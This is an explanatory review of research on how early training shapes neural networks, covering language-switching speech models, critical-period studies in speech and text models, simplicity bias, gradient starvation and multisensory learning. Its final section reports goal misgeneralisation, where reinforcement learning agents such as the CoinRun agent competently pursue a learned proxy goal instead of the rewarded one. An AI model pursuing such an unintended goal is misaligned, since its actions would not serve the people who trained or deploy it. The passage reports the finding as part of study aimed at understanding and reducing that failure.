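Children adopted into a family that speaks another language usually forget their first one. The Korean-born adults in *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults* (2003) had grown up in French families and did no better on tests of Korean than French people who had never been exposed to it. Training can reveal a difference that such tests miss. In *Early development of abstract language knowledge* (2017), Choi, Cutler and Broersma taught 29 Korean-born adults in the Netherlands to tell apart three Korean versions of "t", where Dutch has only one. Before the training they did as badly as 29 Dutch controls, but they improved faster over less than two weeks. Those who had left Korea before six months of age gained as much as those who had left at 17 months or later.

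The maturing brain may lose plasticity on a biological timetable and so preserve what it learned before, or learning itself may make early learning hard to erase. Artificial networks learn but do not mature, so Plantinga and colleagues used them to imitate adoption. They trained speech-recognition models on French, German or English, then abruptly switched them to one of the other two.

### From German to French

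Each model has a 12-layer encoder, which turns recorded sound into activations, and a 6-layer decoder, which generates the text piece by piece from those activations and the text so far. There were about 1,000 hours of recordings per language. Most experiments switched languages after 8,400 updates, when a German model still got 13.8% of words wrong and a French model 34.2%. The switch changed only the recordings and the list of word pieces, and the models kept all their weights.

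Plantinga and colleagues never lowered the learning rate, so small late steps can't explain why anything from the first language survived. The rate rose linearly over the first 12,000 updates and had reached only 70% of its final value when the language switched. The early data therefore had smaller steps than the later data, though in training they often have larger ones.

To track the loss of German, the researchers connected the changing encoder to the decoder of the original German model. After 4,000 updates on French, this combination predicted the next piece of German text correctly 25.9% of the time. It scored 25.4% with randomly shuffled audio, which is the chance level here, so the decoder was guessing almost entirely from the preceding text. The old decoder could no longer use the encoder's activations, but the encoder may still have held information about German sounds in a rearranged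 form.

Meanwhile, the German-first models learned French quickly. They reached 80% accuracy after 3,000 updates, 30% fewer than new models needed, and finished at 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for models trained only on French. Both groups had the same total number of updates, so the German-first models reached this accuracy with less training on French.

### Phoneme probes

A phoneme is a speech sound that distinguishes words, as "b" and "p" distinguish "bat" and "pat". Plantinga and colleagues froze each model and fitted a separate linear probe to every encoder layer, which had to name the phoneme in each short slice of German speech. In all the models the probes worked best in layers 5 to 8. To compare results across language pairs, the researchers rescaled the accuracy $a$ of each probe:

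$$\text{score} = \frac{a - a_{\text{French-only}}}{a_{\text{German-only}} - a_{\text{French-only}}}$$

A score of 0 matches a model that never heard German, and a score of 1 matches a model that heard nothing else.

Experience with any related language might raise this score, so the researchers included models that had learned English before French. In layers 1 to 4, the probes recognised German phonemes better in both the German-first and the English-first models than in French-only ones. English and German are both Germanic languages, so features useful for one are probably useful for the other. But the German-first models did better than the English-first ones in layers 1 to 4 and, less strongly, in layers 5 to 8. There was no clear advantage in layers 9 to 12.

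The researchers repeated the comparison for all six ways of switching between the three languages. In the early and middle layers, models that had once been trained on the tested language outperformed the controls ($p = 0.016$). This is the lowest value their test can give with six pairs (1/64), so the difference went the same way in all six. They excluded 5 of their 93 models because the probes worked very poorly on them. Two of these were English-first controls, and dropping weak controls makes it harder for the German-first models to outperform the controls that remain.

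### Representational similarity analysis

Two networks trained separately may use different units for the same sound, so they can't be meaningfully compared unit by unit. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compares them by which inputs each network treats as similar. The method comes from neuroscience, and the review *Representational maps in the brain* describes its use on human brain scans and recordings from monkey neurons, which also can't be matched unit by unit.

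Plantinga and colleagues took 500 German recordings held out of training. For a given layer, they averaged the activations over each recording to get one list of numbers, then computed the cosine similarity of all 124,750 pairs of recordings. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They did the same for another model and calculated the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of similarities. If both models rank the pairs in the same order of similarity, $\rho$ is 1, even if no unit in one model behaves like any unit in the other.

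A correlation like this means little without benchmarks. Two models trained on the same language from different random weights give an upper bound, because even they don't agree perfectly. A German-only and a French-only model give a lower bound, which lies above zero because both have learned to recognise speech. The trace is the position of the German-first model between these bounds:

$$\text{trace} = \frac{\rho(\text{German-first}, \text{German-only}) - \rho_{\text{low}}}{\rho_{\text{high}} - \rho_{\text{low}}}$$

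In layers 1 to 4, the trace stopped shrinking after about 15,000 updates on French and settled at 8.3% (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 13.7%), so most of these layers' resemblance to a German model had disappeared. The English-first controls settled at 6.3% (2.4% to 10.2%). Both traces are distinguishable from zero but not from each other, because the 2-point gap is smaller than either margin of error. The similarity scores are evidence that early exposure to a Germanic language has a lasting effect, but they can't establish that any of this effect is specific to German.

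### Relearning and the layer swap

Relearning separates German from English much more clearly. When retrained on German, the German-first models needed 14.3% fewer steps than French-only models and 12.8% fewer than the English-first controls, with 95% intervals of only about two points either way. Together, the two figures imply that early English saved just 1.7%:

$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.143}{1 - 0.128} \approx 0.017$$

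English-first models had about three quarters of the similarity trace but only about an eighth of the relearning savings. The similarity figures are too imprecise to rely on the exact fraction, but the gap suggests that much of the similarity RSA detected has little to do with faster relearning.

To find out which layers helped German-first models relearn German faster, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of four encoder layers between German-first and French-only models. Transplanted layers don't work well with the layers around them at first, because the two models carry information in different units. The researchers therefore trained the outer parts of the transplanted group on French for 2,000 steps, with the rest of the model frozen. They then trained both hybrids on German and compared how quickly they learned. Because both hybrids had gone through the same procedure, any general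 damage from it should largely cancel out in the comparison.

The gap between the hybrids was smallest when the researchers exchanged layers 1 to 4. How small is less clear, because the paper describes the result in different ways: the abstract reports that the advantage disappeared, while the introduction mentions only a significant fraction of it. Even a gap of zero would not put the whole advantage in the early layers. Suppose that layers 1 to 4 contribute $e$ to the original advantage, the rest of the model contributes $r$, and the two simply add up. After the exchange, the mostly German-first hybrid keeps $r$ and the mostly French-only hybrid gains $e$, so the gap becomes

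$$(e + r) \;\rightarrow\; (r - e)$$

It vanishes when $e = r$, that is, when the four early layers account for half of the advantage. If they accounted for all of it, the mostly French-only hybrid would relearn German faster.

The swap is still better evidence than the similarity scores. RSA finds a difference between networks, but that difference might be left over from early training and have no effect. Exchanging layers tests their effect on learning directly, and the overlap between German and English traces doesn't affect the result. But the 2,000 steps on French could have altered the transplanted layers before the test began.

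### Why early layers might keep a trace

Plantinga and colleagues argue that low-level features are hard to revise because later layers depend on them. Changing how layer 2 encodes a burst of noise disrupts every layer that uses that encoding, whereas few computations depend on a high-level category such as a word. They cite work by Achille and colleagues, in which image classifiers were lastingly harmed by early training on blurred pictures but not on upside-down ones, which keep their fine detail.

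The early layers might also have kept their German features simply because learning French required little change to them. French and German speech share many acoustic patterns, and a feature that already works for French produces little error to correct. To test whether later layers instead hold the early ones in place, researchers could train German-first models on sounds that need quite different low-level features. If later layers do have this effect, some German features should survive even then, and the models should have trouble with the new sounds. There is no sign of such trouble so far, since German-first models learned French faster than new models did.

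The size of the trace also depended on how long the models trained on their first language. When the researchers lengthened this phase from 3,400 to 5,000 updates, the trace in layers 1 to 4 roughly doubled, from about 4% to 8%, averaged over four language switches. It was largest between 5,000 and 6,700 updates and had begun to fall slowly by 8,400. These percentages are on a scale where 100% is perfect similarity, so they are not directly comparable with the 8.3% above. Three of the four switches followed this pattern, but in models that switched from English to French, the trace kept growing.

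The rise is clearer than the decline, and the learning rate may confound both. It was still climbing during the first phase, from 28% of its final value at 3,400 updates to 70% at 8,400, so models with longer exposure were also trained with larger steps. Measuring savings after each length of exposure would be a useful check. If relearning is also fastest after 5,000 or 6,000 updates, the peak matters for learning as well as similarity.

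Studies of adoptees have not found that longer exposure to a first language leaves a stronger trace. In *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (2021) played speech sounds to Swedes adopted from China between the ages of 5 months and 4 years, and recorded their brain activity. More than 15 years after adoption, none could speak Chinese, yet their brains, like those of native Chinese speakers, responded more strongly to a change of Mandarin tone than to a change of Swedish vowel. The strength of the response did not correlate with age at adoption, though a moderate relationship would be easy to miss in the 18 people analysed. This result, like the gains of the youngest Korean adoptees, would fit a trace that forms quickly and then levels off.

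German learned later in training might leave an equally strong trace, so a lasting trace alone does not establish a sensitive period. Plantinga and colleagues tested the speech models for savings only in the language the models had learned first. A more direct test would be to put the 8,400 updates of German in the middle of French training, finish with the same long stretch of French, and compare the savings. If the savings were just as large, the models would have retained something of German without having a sensitive period for learning it.

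### Models without critical-period effects

Research on human language describes three critical-period effects. People who meet their first language late, as some deaf people do, tend not to master it fully. People who start a second language late tend to end up less proficient in it. People who move away as adults tend to keep their first language, whereas young children who do so can lose theirs. The first effect is hard to imitate in a network, but the other two are easier to test. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) looked for both in HuBERT, a model that learns from sound without transcripts, in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* HuBERT predicts labels for hidden stretches of a recording, using labels that a computer generates by sorting sounds into groups.

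They trained it on recordings of adults talking to small children at home, in English and either French or Japanese. Ten versions of the model spent between 5,000 and 120,000 steps on the first language, and then every version spent 120,000 steps on the second. The test used three clips, such as "dig", "dog" and another speaker's "dig". Koga and colleagues measured the distances $d$ between the model's activations for the clips and computed

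$$\Delta = d(\text{other}, X) - d(\text{target}, X)$$

where $X$ is the second speaker's "dig", the target is the matching word and the other is "dog". A positive $\Delta$ counts as a correct answer.

The models showed neither human pattern. When English was the second language, starting it later generally improved English accuracy or left it unchanged. When English was the first language, longer exposure to it led to more forgetting. Models that switched early even improved in English while training on the other language, because they still had much to learn about speech in general and had learned little English that they could forget.

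The benefit of a late start is hard to interpret because the labels for the second language came from the model's own state at the switch. A model that switched after 5,000 steps had poor features and probably produced poor labels, which it then trained on for another 120,000 steps. Later starters could have done better because their labels were better, even if their plasticity had declined somewhat. Koga and colleagues also found that every model with a different first language ended up worse at English than one trained only on English, especially when the first phase was short. This is a kind of impairment, though the labels may again be responsible.

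Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested text models. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models on two languages, making six passes through 600 million tokens of each. Some models trained on both languages in alternating batches from the start, while others finished training on German or Finnish before starting English. The models that started English later learned it about as well as those trained on both languages from the start, or slightly better. When English came first, models quickly lost nearly all of it once English training stopped. Training for 48 passes per language instead of six did not protect the first language.

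Both human patterns appeared only when the researchers reduced plasticity deliberately. After the first language, they added a penalty for changing the weights that had mattered most for it. The method is called elastic weight consolidation, and the loss takes roughly the form

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{second}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ when training on the first language ended, $F_i$ is its Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's outputs depend on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a large $\lambda$, models kept their first language but hardly learned the second, while with a small $\lambda$ they learned the second and lost the first. Constantinescu and colleagues chose a value that left models about equally good at both languages. A penalty on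 change should be expected to preserve old knowledge and obstruct new learning, but the experiment shows that one loss of plasticity can produce both human patterns together.

The ordinary models may have remained plastic partly because of how the researchers trained them. Constantinescu and colleagues restarted the learning rate when the second language began, as is usual in fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that this could have hidden a critical period. In Pawlak's work, restarting the learning rate also repaired most of the damage from training on blurred pictures. The language models were also less than fluent. The GPT-2 models preferred the grammatical sentence in about 75% of test pairs, whereas people agree with the test's answers 89% of the time. In *Probing for experience-driven critical period effects in a large language model*, Muller, Lin and colleagues (2025) later looked at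 individual grammatical rules from studies of people and mostly found no human-like effects either.

### What a behavioural test can miss

These results conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest. Plantinga and colleagues describe their findings as critical-period effects, but their models show neither of the two human patterns. The models learned French faster after German and lost the ability to recognise German within 4,000 updates. The behavioural results are largely consistent in showing that an ordinary network can learn a second language late and will forget the first if training on it stops.

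The studies differ in where the researchers looked for traces of the first language. Koga and colleagues used activations from HuBERT's ninth layer, which represents phonemes well. In the recognition models, probes found the trace of German in layers 1 to 4 but no clear advantage in layers 9 to 12. Layers of different networks don't correspond exactly, but the test by Koga and colleagues could have missed a trace confined to HuBERT's early layers. They also didn't retrain their models on the first language to measure savings.

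One of the text experiments came close to measuring whether a lost first language is easier to relearn. After the switch away from English, scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, fell less than scores on the grammar test. Models are fine-tuned on some of GLUE's English examples before testing, so they had a chance to recover lost English. But the comparison needs a model that has never seen English and receives the same fine-tuning. Without that control, the smaller fall could reflect how easy the tasks are to learn.

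A trace of the first language can also remain without affecting what a model does. The German-first and French-only models were almost equally accurate in French, even though their early layers differed. Pierce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language*, found a similar pattern in children who had left China before the age of three and spoke only French. These children did as well as other French speakers on a memory task with French sounds, but they also used brain regions involved in cognitive control.

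Equal accuracy does not quite rule out an influence on behaviour, because two models can make the same number of mistakes but of different kinds. A forced-choice test would be more sensitive. French speakers pronounce "p" without the puff of air that usually follows it in German, so a French "p" can sound like "b" to German speakers. Researchers could give the models recordings of sounds halfway between a French "b" and a French "p" and count how often each model writes "b". If the German-first models did so more often than both the French-only models and the English-first controls, their early training on German would still be influencing how they transcribe French.

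## Classifiers offered two cues that both predict the answer

If every square in a set of training pictures is red and every circle is blue, a network can learn to sort them by shape or by colour with the same training error. It might come to rely on the cue it learned first, or on the more salient cue, meaning the one this kind of network picks up more easily. Networks usually learn salient cues early, so these two explanations are hard to tell apart unless an experiment changes which cue the network learns first.

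### Salience without a head start

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 pictures, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. In some training sets, two of these properties always went together, so that triangles, for example, were always red. After training image classifiers on these sets, the researchers used linear probes to measure how well they could recover each cue from the activations. Colour was much easier to recover than shape when both gave the answer, and shape was easier to recover than texture when those two did. The order was the same in untrained networks with random weights. In AlexNet, one of the two designs they tested, training even made the less recoverable cue harder to recover from some layers than it had been before.

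In a separate experiment, Hermann and Lampinen tested which cue small networks rely on, using lists of 32 ones and zeros as inputs. Half of each list contained an easy cue, which a single layer can extract. The other half contained a hard cue, which requires combining several inputs and matched the right answer in 90% of the examples. They varied how often the easy cue matched the answer, then tested each network on data in which only one of the cues was informative. Even when the easy cue was right only 80% of the time, the networks relied on it more than on the more accurate hard cue. They could learn the hard cue, because they used it when the easy one was uninformative.

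Salience, which also affects the choices of Brown and Young's maze agents, can simply be a matter of size. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call it "availability" and varied it independently of how well a cue predicts the answer. In artificial data, they made one cue more available by multiplying its values. When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the larger one. When it was 64 times larger, they relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would, even if it was right only 85% of the time. The comparison is with the best classifier because it may also make some use of a weaker cue. The bias grew with the number of layers. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the class, an 18-layer network also relied too heavily on whichever shape was larger. This could help explain why classifiers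 often rely on a photograph's background instead of the object in front of it.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reports the most extreme result. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, and a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. To find out which half a trained network used, the researchers replaced one half with the same half of a randomly chosen picture. The network's performance fell to chance when the digits were random but hardly changed when the photographs were, so the network had ignored the vehicles.

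In some of the artificial datasets, the simplest cue allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the more complex cues allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simplest one. Combining the answers of several networks did not solve this problem, and neither did training on inputs slightly altered to cause mistakes.

In these data, one cue was simpler than another if a boundary needed fewer straight pieces to separate the classes as well as the cue allowed. Simplicity is harder to define precisely for natural pictures. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined it rigorously for networks with one hidden layer.

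### Changing which feature comes first

Unlike these experiments, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) changed the order of learning. It also removed the competition between cues by giving networks a separate output for each of two unrelated features, so the networks had to learn both. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. Networks with four layers reached perfect accuracy on both, including on new data.

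The researchers then measured how much of the variation in a layer's activations each feature accounted for. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$, measured from their average, and $W f(x)$ is the best linear prediction of it from the value of feature $f$, the share is

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|W f(x) - \phi(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(x)\|^2}$$

When a network learned both features together, the easy one accounted for far more of the variation in its activations just before the output. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first and then added the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had the larger share.

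Some of the remaining gap reflects how the researchers measured the hard feature. A network can compute it in several ways, each with different intermediate results, but their measure included only the final answer. So they repeated the analysis with all 16 possible patterns of the four inputs. The gap then disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature had a slightly larger share. The gap remained large in networks that had learned both features together. A feature learned earlier can therefore take up more of the representation than one learned equally well later.

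ResNets were an exception, representing shape more strongly than colour in pictures of single objects, although they had learned colour first. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, were another exception, with a slight bias towards the hard feature. In the 2025 follow-up *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues still conclude that learning order explains only part of the difference. They add that other researchers have found similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

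A feature can account for a large share of the variation in a network's activations without being more important to the current task. By adding a fixed pattern to the activations, Lampinen and colleagues could reverse a network's answers about either feature without affecting the other, and reversing answers about the hard feature took a smaller change. But the imbalance can affect classifiers trained later on those activations. Lampinen and colleagues fitted new classifiers to the activations of trained networks, using labels that both features predicted equally well. In a forced-choice test, these classifiers followed the easy feature if both features had been highly reliable, and used the two about equally if neither had been. Running the same test on networks that had learned the features in opposite orders would show how much a head start alone can shift the choice.

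The imbalance also complicates representational similarity analysis, one of the methods Plantinga and colleagues used to look for German in their speech models. Two networks that compute the same kind of hard features can look less similar to each other than either does to a network that computes only easy ones. The speech models' similarity scores could likewise depend mostly on a few simple properties of sound.

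### A race between two pathways

Kleinman and colleagues used deep linear networks to explain how a head start could determine which of two equally good cues a network relies on. These networks only multiply and add, so several layers can't compute anything that one layer couldn't, but they learn differently from one layer. The researchers gave each network two separate pathways, like two eyes, and added the pathways' outputs.

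A simplified version shows the effect of depth. The numbers are an illustration, not a result from the paper. Suppose that two inputs are always equal, and each passes through its own chain of $L$ weights. If the weights in a chain all equal $w$, the strength of the pathway is $u = w^L$. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the error multiplied by the other weights in its chain, $w^{L-1}$. When the correct total strength is 1, the two strengths change as follows:

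$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = L\,u_i^{\,2-2/L}\,(1 - u_1 - u_2)$$

The first pathway starts at 0.01 and the second at 0.001, as if the first had already had some training. The last column of the table shows how long the second pathway takes to reach a strength of 0.9 if the cues later separate. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Layers | What stays constant while both cues agree | Final strengths | Recovery time |
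|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the difference, $u_1 - u_2$ | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.6 |
| 2 | the ratio, $u_1 / u_2$ | 0.91 and 0.09 | 2.2 |
| 3 | $u_2^{-1/3} - u_1^{-1/3}$ | 0.996 and 0.004 | 6.3 |

With one layer, both pathways grow by the same amount, and the small lead hardly matters. With two layers, each grows in proportion to its size, so the stronger pathway stays ten times stronger. With three, the stronger pathway grows proportionally faster than the weaker one, and its lead widens from 10 to about 256 times. Once the strengths add up to 1, the error and all gradients are zero, so resetting the learning rate, as Pawlak did after the blur, would do nothing.

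A forced-choice test can hide how weakly a network prefers one cue. If the first input is 1 and the second is −1, the output is $u_1 - u_2$, which is 0.009 for a one-layer network and 0.99 for a three-layer network. A test that records only the output's sign would count both networks as following the first cue, even though a little noise could reverse the one-layer network's answer.

The model also has a sensitive period. Suppose the pathways start out equal and something blocks one of them. If the block starts at the beginning and lasts long enough, the other pathway learns almost all of the answer. If it starts when both have reached 0.4, only 0.2 of the answer is left to learn, and the final split is 0.6 to 0.4. After the error has reached zero, blocking a pathway changes nothing. The period ends because there is nothing left to learn, without any change in the learning rule.

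Kleinman and colleagues found this pattern in networks with four layers per pathway and a constant learning rate. When they blocked one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every feature. A block of the same length starting at epoch 400 affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and one starting at epoch 750 had almost no effect. Networks with nonlinear units behaved similarly.

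In another experiment, they blocked one pathway for the first 200 epochs and permanently removed a single feature from the other. The blocked pathway later learned only that feature. This matches an animal experiment in which the biologist R. W. Guillery closed one of each animal's eyes and damaged a small part of the other. The eye that had been closed later took over only the part of the visual field where it had no competition from the damaged eye.

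### When later data separate the cues

Zero error protects the split only while the cues agree. Suppose that in later training the first input becomes random and only the second predicts the answer. The second pathway now has an error to correct, and in the simplified model its strength grows at the rate

$$\frac{du_2}{dt} = L\,u_2^{\,2-2/L}\,(1 - u_2)$$

Growth depends on the pathway's own size, so recovery starts slowly. With three layers, the pathway needs 4.3 of the 6.3 units of time to grow from 0.004 to 0.1. An untrained pathway that started at 0.001 would need 10.0 units to reach 0.9, so the neglected pathway learns faster than a new one. It is slower only than a pathway that received a larger share initially. By the tests for a trapped prior, this network does eventually switch, though late.

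Kleinman and colleagues studied a case in which later data don't fully determine the result. They trained deep linear networks to fill in the missing entries of a 100-by-100 table of rank 5, meaning that it was built from five independent patterns. The networks first trained on a table of rank 10, then on the rank-5 table for 30,000 epochs at a constant learning rate.

With 2,000 known entries, long training on the first table made the networks worse at predicting the missing entries of the second, but with 3,000 or 4,000 the first table had no lasting effect. Many possible tables fit 2,000 entries, and early training influenced which of them the network ended up with. Even with 2,000 entries, training first on a simpler table, of rank 2, did no harm. Single-layer networks were also unaffected, but only because they could not predict missing entries even without the early training.

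### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which never reaches exactly zero. If the right answer $y$ is 1 or −1 and the network's output is $\hat{y}$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y\hat{y}})$, and the size of its gradient with respect to the output is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,y\hat{y}}}$$

In a two-class classifier trained with logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the network's output has a magnitude of 0.5 when the network gives both answers equal probability. If one cue already produces an output of 5 in favor of the right answer, the magnitude is about 0.0067, some 75 times smaller. The network has to learn every other cue in that example from this smaller gradient. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for one case of this effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

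Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a more general definition: one feature starves another if strengthening the first would reduce the network's final response to the second. They proved that this happens in two-class problems when two features of unequal strength occur together in examples and the network is so wide that training hardly changes its internal features. In a small demonstration, they shifted two groups of points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them. A network that had used both coordinates to tell the groups apart now used only one. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore its use of the second coordinate.

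Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on large outputs to the loss:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y\hat{y}}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\hat{y}^2$$

A network can then no longer reduce its loss by growing ever more confident in one cue. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits coloured red or green. Colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training pictures but in only 10% of the test pictures. An ordinary network classified 23.7% of the test pictures correctly, a network with the penalty 68.4%, and a network trained on grey digits 73.0%. The network with the penalty had also learned the colour cue. When tested on the colours alone, it did as badly as the ordinary network but was much less confident, so the digit could outweigh the colour when both cues were present.

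The method also worked on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and fewer than 1% of the training pictures showed blond men. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%. These gains came partly from careful tuning. The researchers chose the settings for the coloured digits with access to the test conditions, and tuned four separate settings for the photographs. A developer who doesn't know which cue will fail couldn't tune the method this way.

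More recent work questions whether overconfidence is the main problem. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks trained on clustered data, in which most examples contain a shortcut, a cue that works in training but not elsewhere. They found that networks learn features of large clusters faster and that these features also have more weight at the end. In the simplest case, where the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the final weight of the feature that belongs to cluster $k$ has size

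$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \|\mu_k\|}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k \|\mu_k\|^2}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the examples, $\|\mu_k\|$ is the distance of its centre from zero, and $\sigma^2$ is the average scatter within clusters. If one cluster has 45% of the examples, another has 5%, and both centres are at distance 1, their weights are 0.31 and 0.05 when the scatter is 1, and 0.98 and 0.83 when it is 0.01. A common feature therefore dominates mainly when the data are scattered. Lim and colleagues show that it can still dominate when a method such as spectral decoupling limits the network's confidence.

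The formula describes the linear function that best fits the data, so a network that fully converges reaches that function whichever feature it learned first. The network learns the common feature first and also gives it the most weight, but both result from how common the feature is. Showing that a network learned a shortcut early and still relies on it therefore doesn't establish that learning it early mattered.

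In other networks, the early phase can matter even without two equally good solutions. *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and very small starting weights. The units first turn towards a few directions set by the data and grow later. This tends to produce simple solutions, but the researchers also constructed a data set on which the early turning leaves the network stuck without fitting its training data. Training stops there even though an error remains, unlike in a deep linear network, where the neglected pathway recovers as soon as there is an error to correct.

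### Combining two senses

Two cues can also complement each other, in which case a network that relies on only one loses accuracy. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, cut each CIFAR-10 picture in half and sent the halves through two pathways that joined later. They blurred the right half for the first part of training, then trained on clear pictures for another 180 epochs. To find out which half each unit used, they changed one half of the picture while keeping the other fixed, and measured how much the unit's activation varied. With $V_L$ and $V_R$ for the variation caused by the left and right halves, they computed

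$$\frac{V_L - V_R}{V_L + V_R}$$

The result is 1 for a unit that responds only to the left half, −1 for one that responds only to the right, and 0 for one that responds equally to both. Most units were near 0 after normal training, but after a long enough blur they responded almost only to the half that had always been clear. Accuracy fell less than this change might suggest, because the network could classify images fairly well from one half.

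In a second experiment, both halves were clear, but at first they came from different pictures, and the network had to name the class of one half, chosen at random. Even after later training on matching halves, most units still responded to only one half instead of combining the two. Something similar could happen when developers train a vision model and a language model separately before joining them, and the researchers recommend training on both kinds of data from the start.

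The loss of accuracy was larger when the task depended on combining the inputs. The researchers trained a transformer to recognise 400 kinds of action from two frames of a video, which together show movement that neither frame shows alone. They paired frames from unrelated videos for a fixed period of training, and when that period came early, final accuracy fell by as much as 20%.

Kleinman and colleagues found that removing one input from a deep linear network could also temporarily stop it from learning about another, but the network eventually discarded this early arrangement and reached the best solution. The inputs in that task were uncorrelated, so the data allowed only one best solution, whereas the lasting split between two pathways arises when the data allow many. Standard nonlinear networks kept the early arrangement even when using both inputs would have been better. The researchers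 attribute this to the more irregular loss of nonlinear networks, in which gradient descent can settle in a poor solution. They did not try the learning-rate restart that helped Pawlak's networks, which would be a useful check on their claim that the impairment is permanent.

Their own fix was to train the network on a different task first. They hid patches of both frames and trained the network to reconstruct them, so that it could use one frame to fill in gaps in the other. They then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs to recognise actions. Networks trained this way were much less sensitive to early mismatched frames, probably because reconstruction leaves an error in every part of both frames, so a network that has learned one source still has to learn the other.

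The comparison has a weakness, though. In the ordinary task, mismatched frames also made the labels unreliable, because each label described only one of the two frames. Reconstruction uses no labels, so the same mismatch may have been a milder problem there.

### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on the wrong cue may still represent the other one in its activations. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) froze all but the last layer of a trained classifier, then retrained that layer on a small set of examples in which the misleading cue no longer predicted the answer. On standard tests with misleading backgrounds or other shortcuts, this performed as well as more elaborate methods. Since the earlier layers did not change, they must already have represented the better cue in a form that a single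 layer could use.

This doesn't hold for every cue. In the experiments with lists of ones and zeros, Hermann and Lampinen could reliably recover the hard cue from the last hidden layer only when the network had relied on it. Even nonlinear decoders did little better. Decoders could often recover the individual inputs that made up the cue, with about 80% accuracy, but not their combination. Retraining only the last layer would not help a network that hadn't relied on the hard cue, because earlier layers would have to learn the combination.

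The choice of examples also matters. The classifiers that Lampinen and colleagues fitted to existing activations favoured the easy cue whenever both cues were highly reliable. Retraining on data in which the two cues still agree could therefore reproduce the original preference. Someone must at least suspect which cue is misleading to collect data that separate them.

Successfully retraining the last layer also doesn't show that the network learned the cue in the first round of training. Hermann and Lampinen fitted probes to a late layer of an AlexNet with random weights, using pictures of large letters made up of small letters. The probes identified both the large and the small letters with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. To attribute the cue to the first round, a researcher would also have to fit a new last layer to an untrained network for comparison.

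## Maze agents trained on one goal and then another

A reinforcement learning agent can earn little reward in a new environment because it competently pursues something other than the rewarded goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this "goal misgeneralisation" and produced the first experimental examples in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In an ordinary failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

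### The agent that ran past the coin

Their best-known agent plays CoinRun, a simple platform game. It starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training.

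An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so success rates need to be compared with a baseline. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

To tell whether an agent had the wrong goal or was incompetent, Langosco and colleagues calculated how likely its path through a small grid would be if it were heading for some goal, and how likely if it were following a rule without one. They put the probability that the agent was pursuing a goal at 99.99% for one that walked to where its goal used to be, and at 7% for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved.

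The CoinRun agent had learned two different proxies, one in the actor, which chooses the moves, and one in the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot the critic rated highest. Measuring only the critic would have led to the wrong prediction of what the agent would do.

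Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere. But another agent, which had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, still used the corner as a guide when the cheese could be anywhere in a region around it, until that region was quite large.

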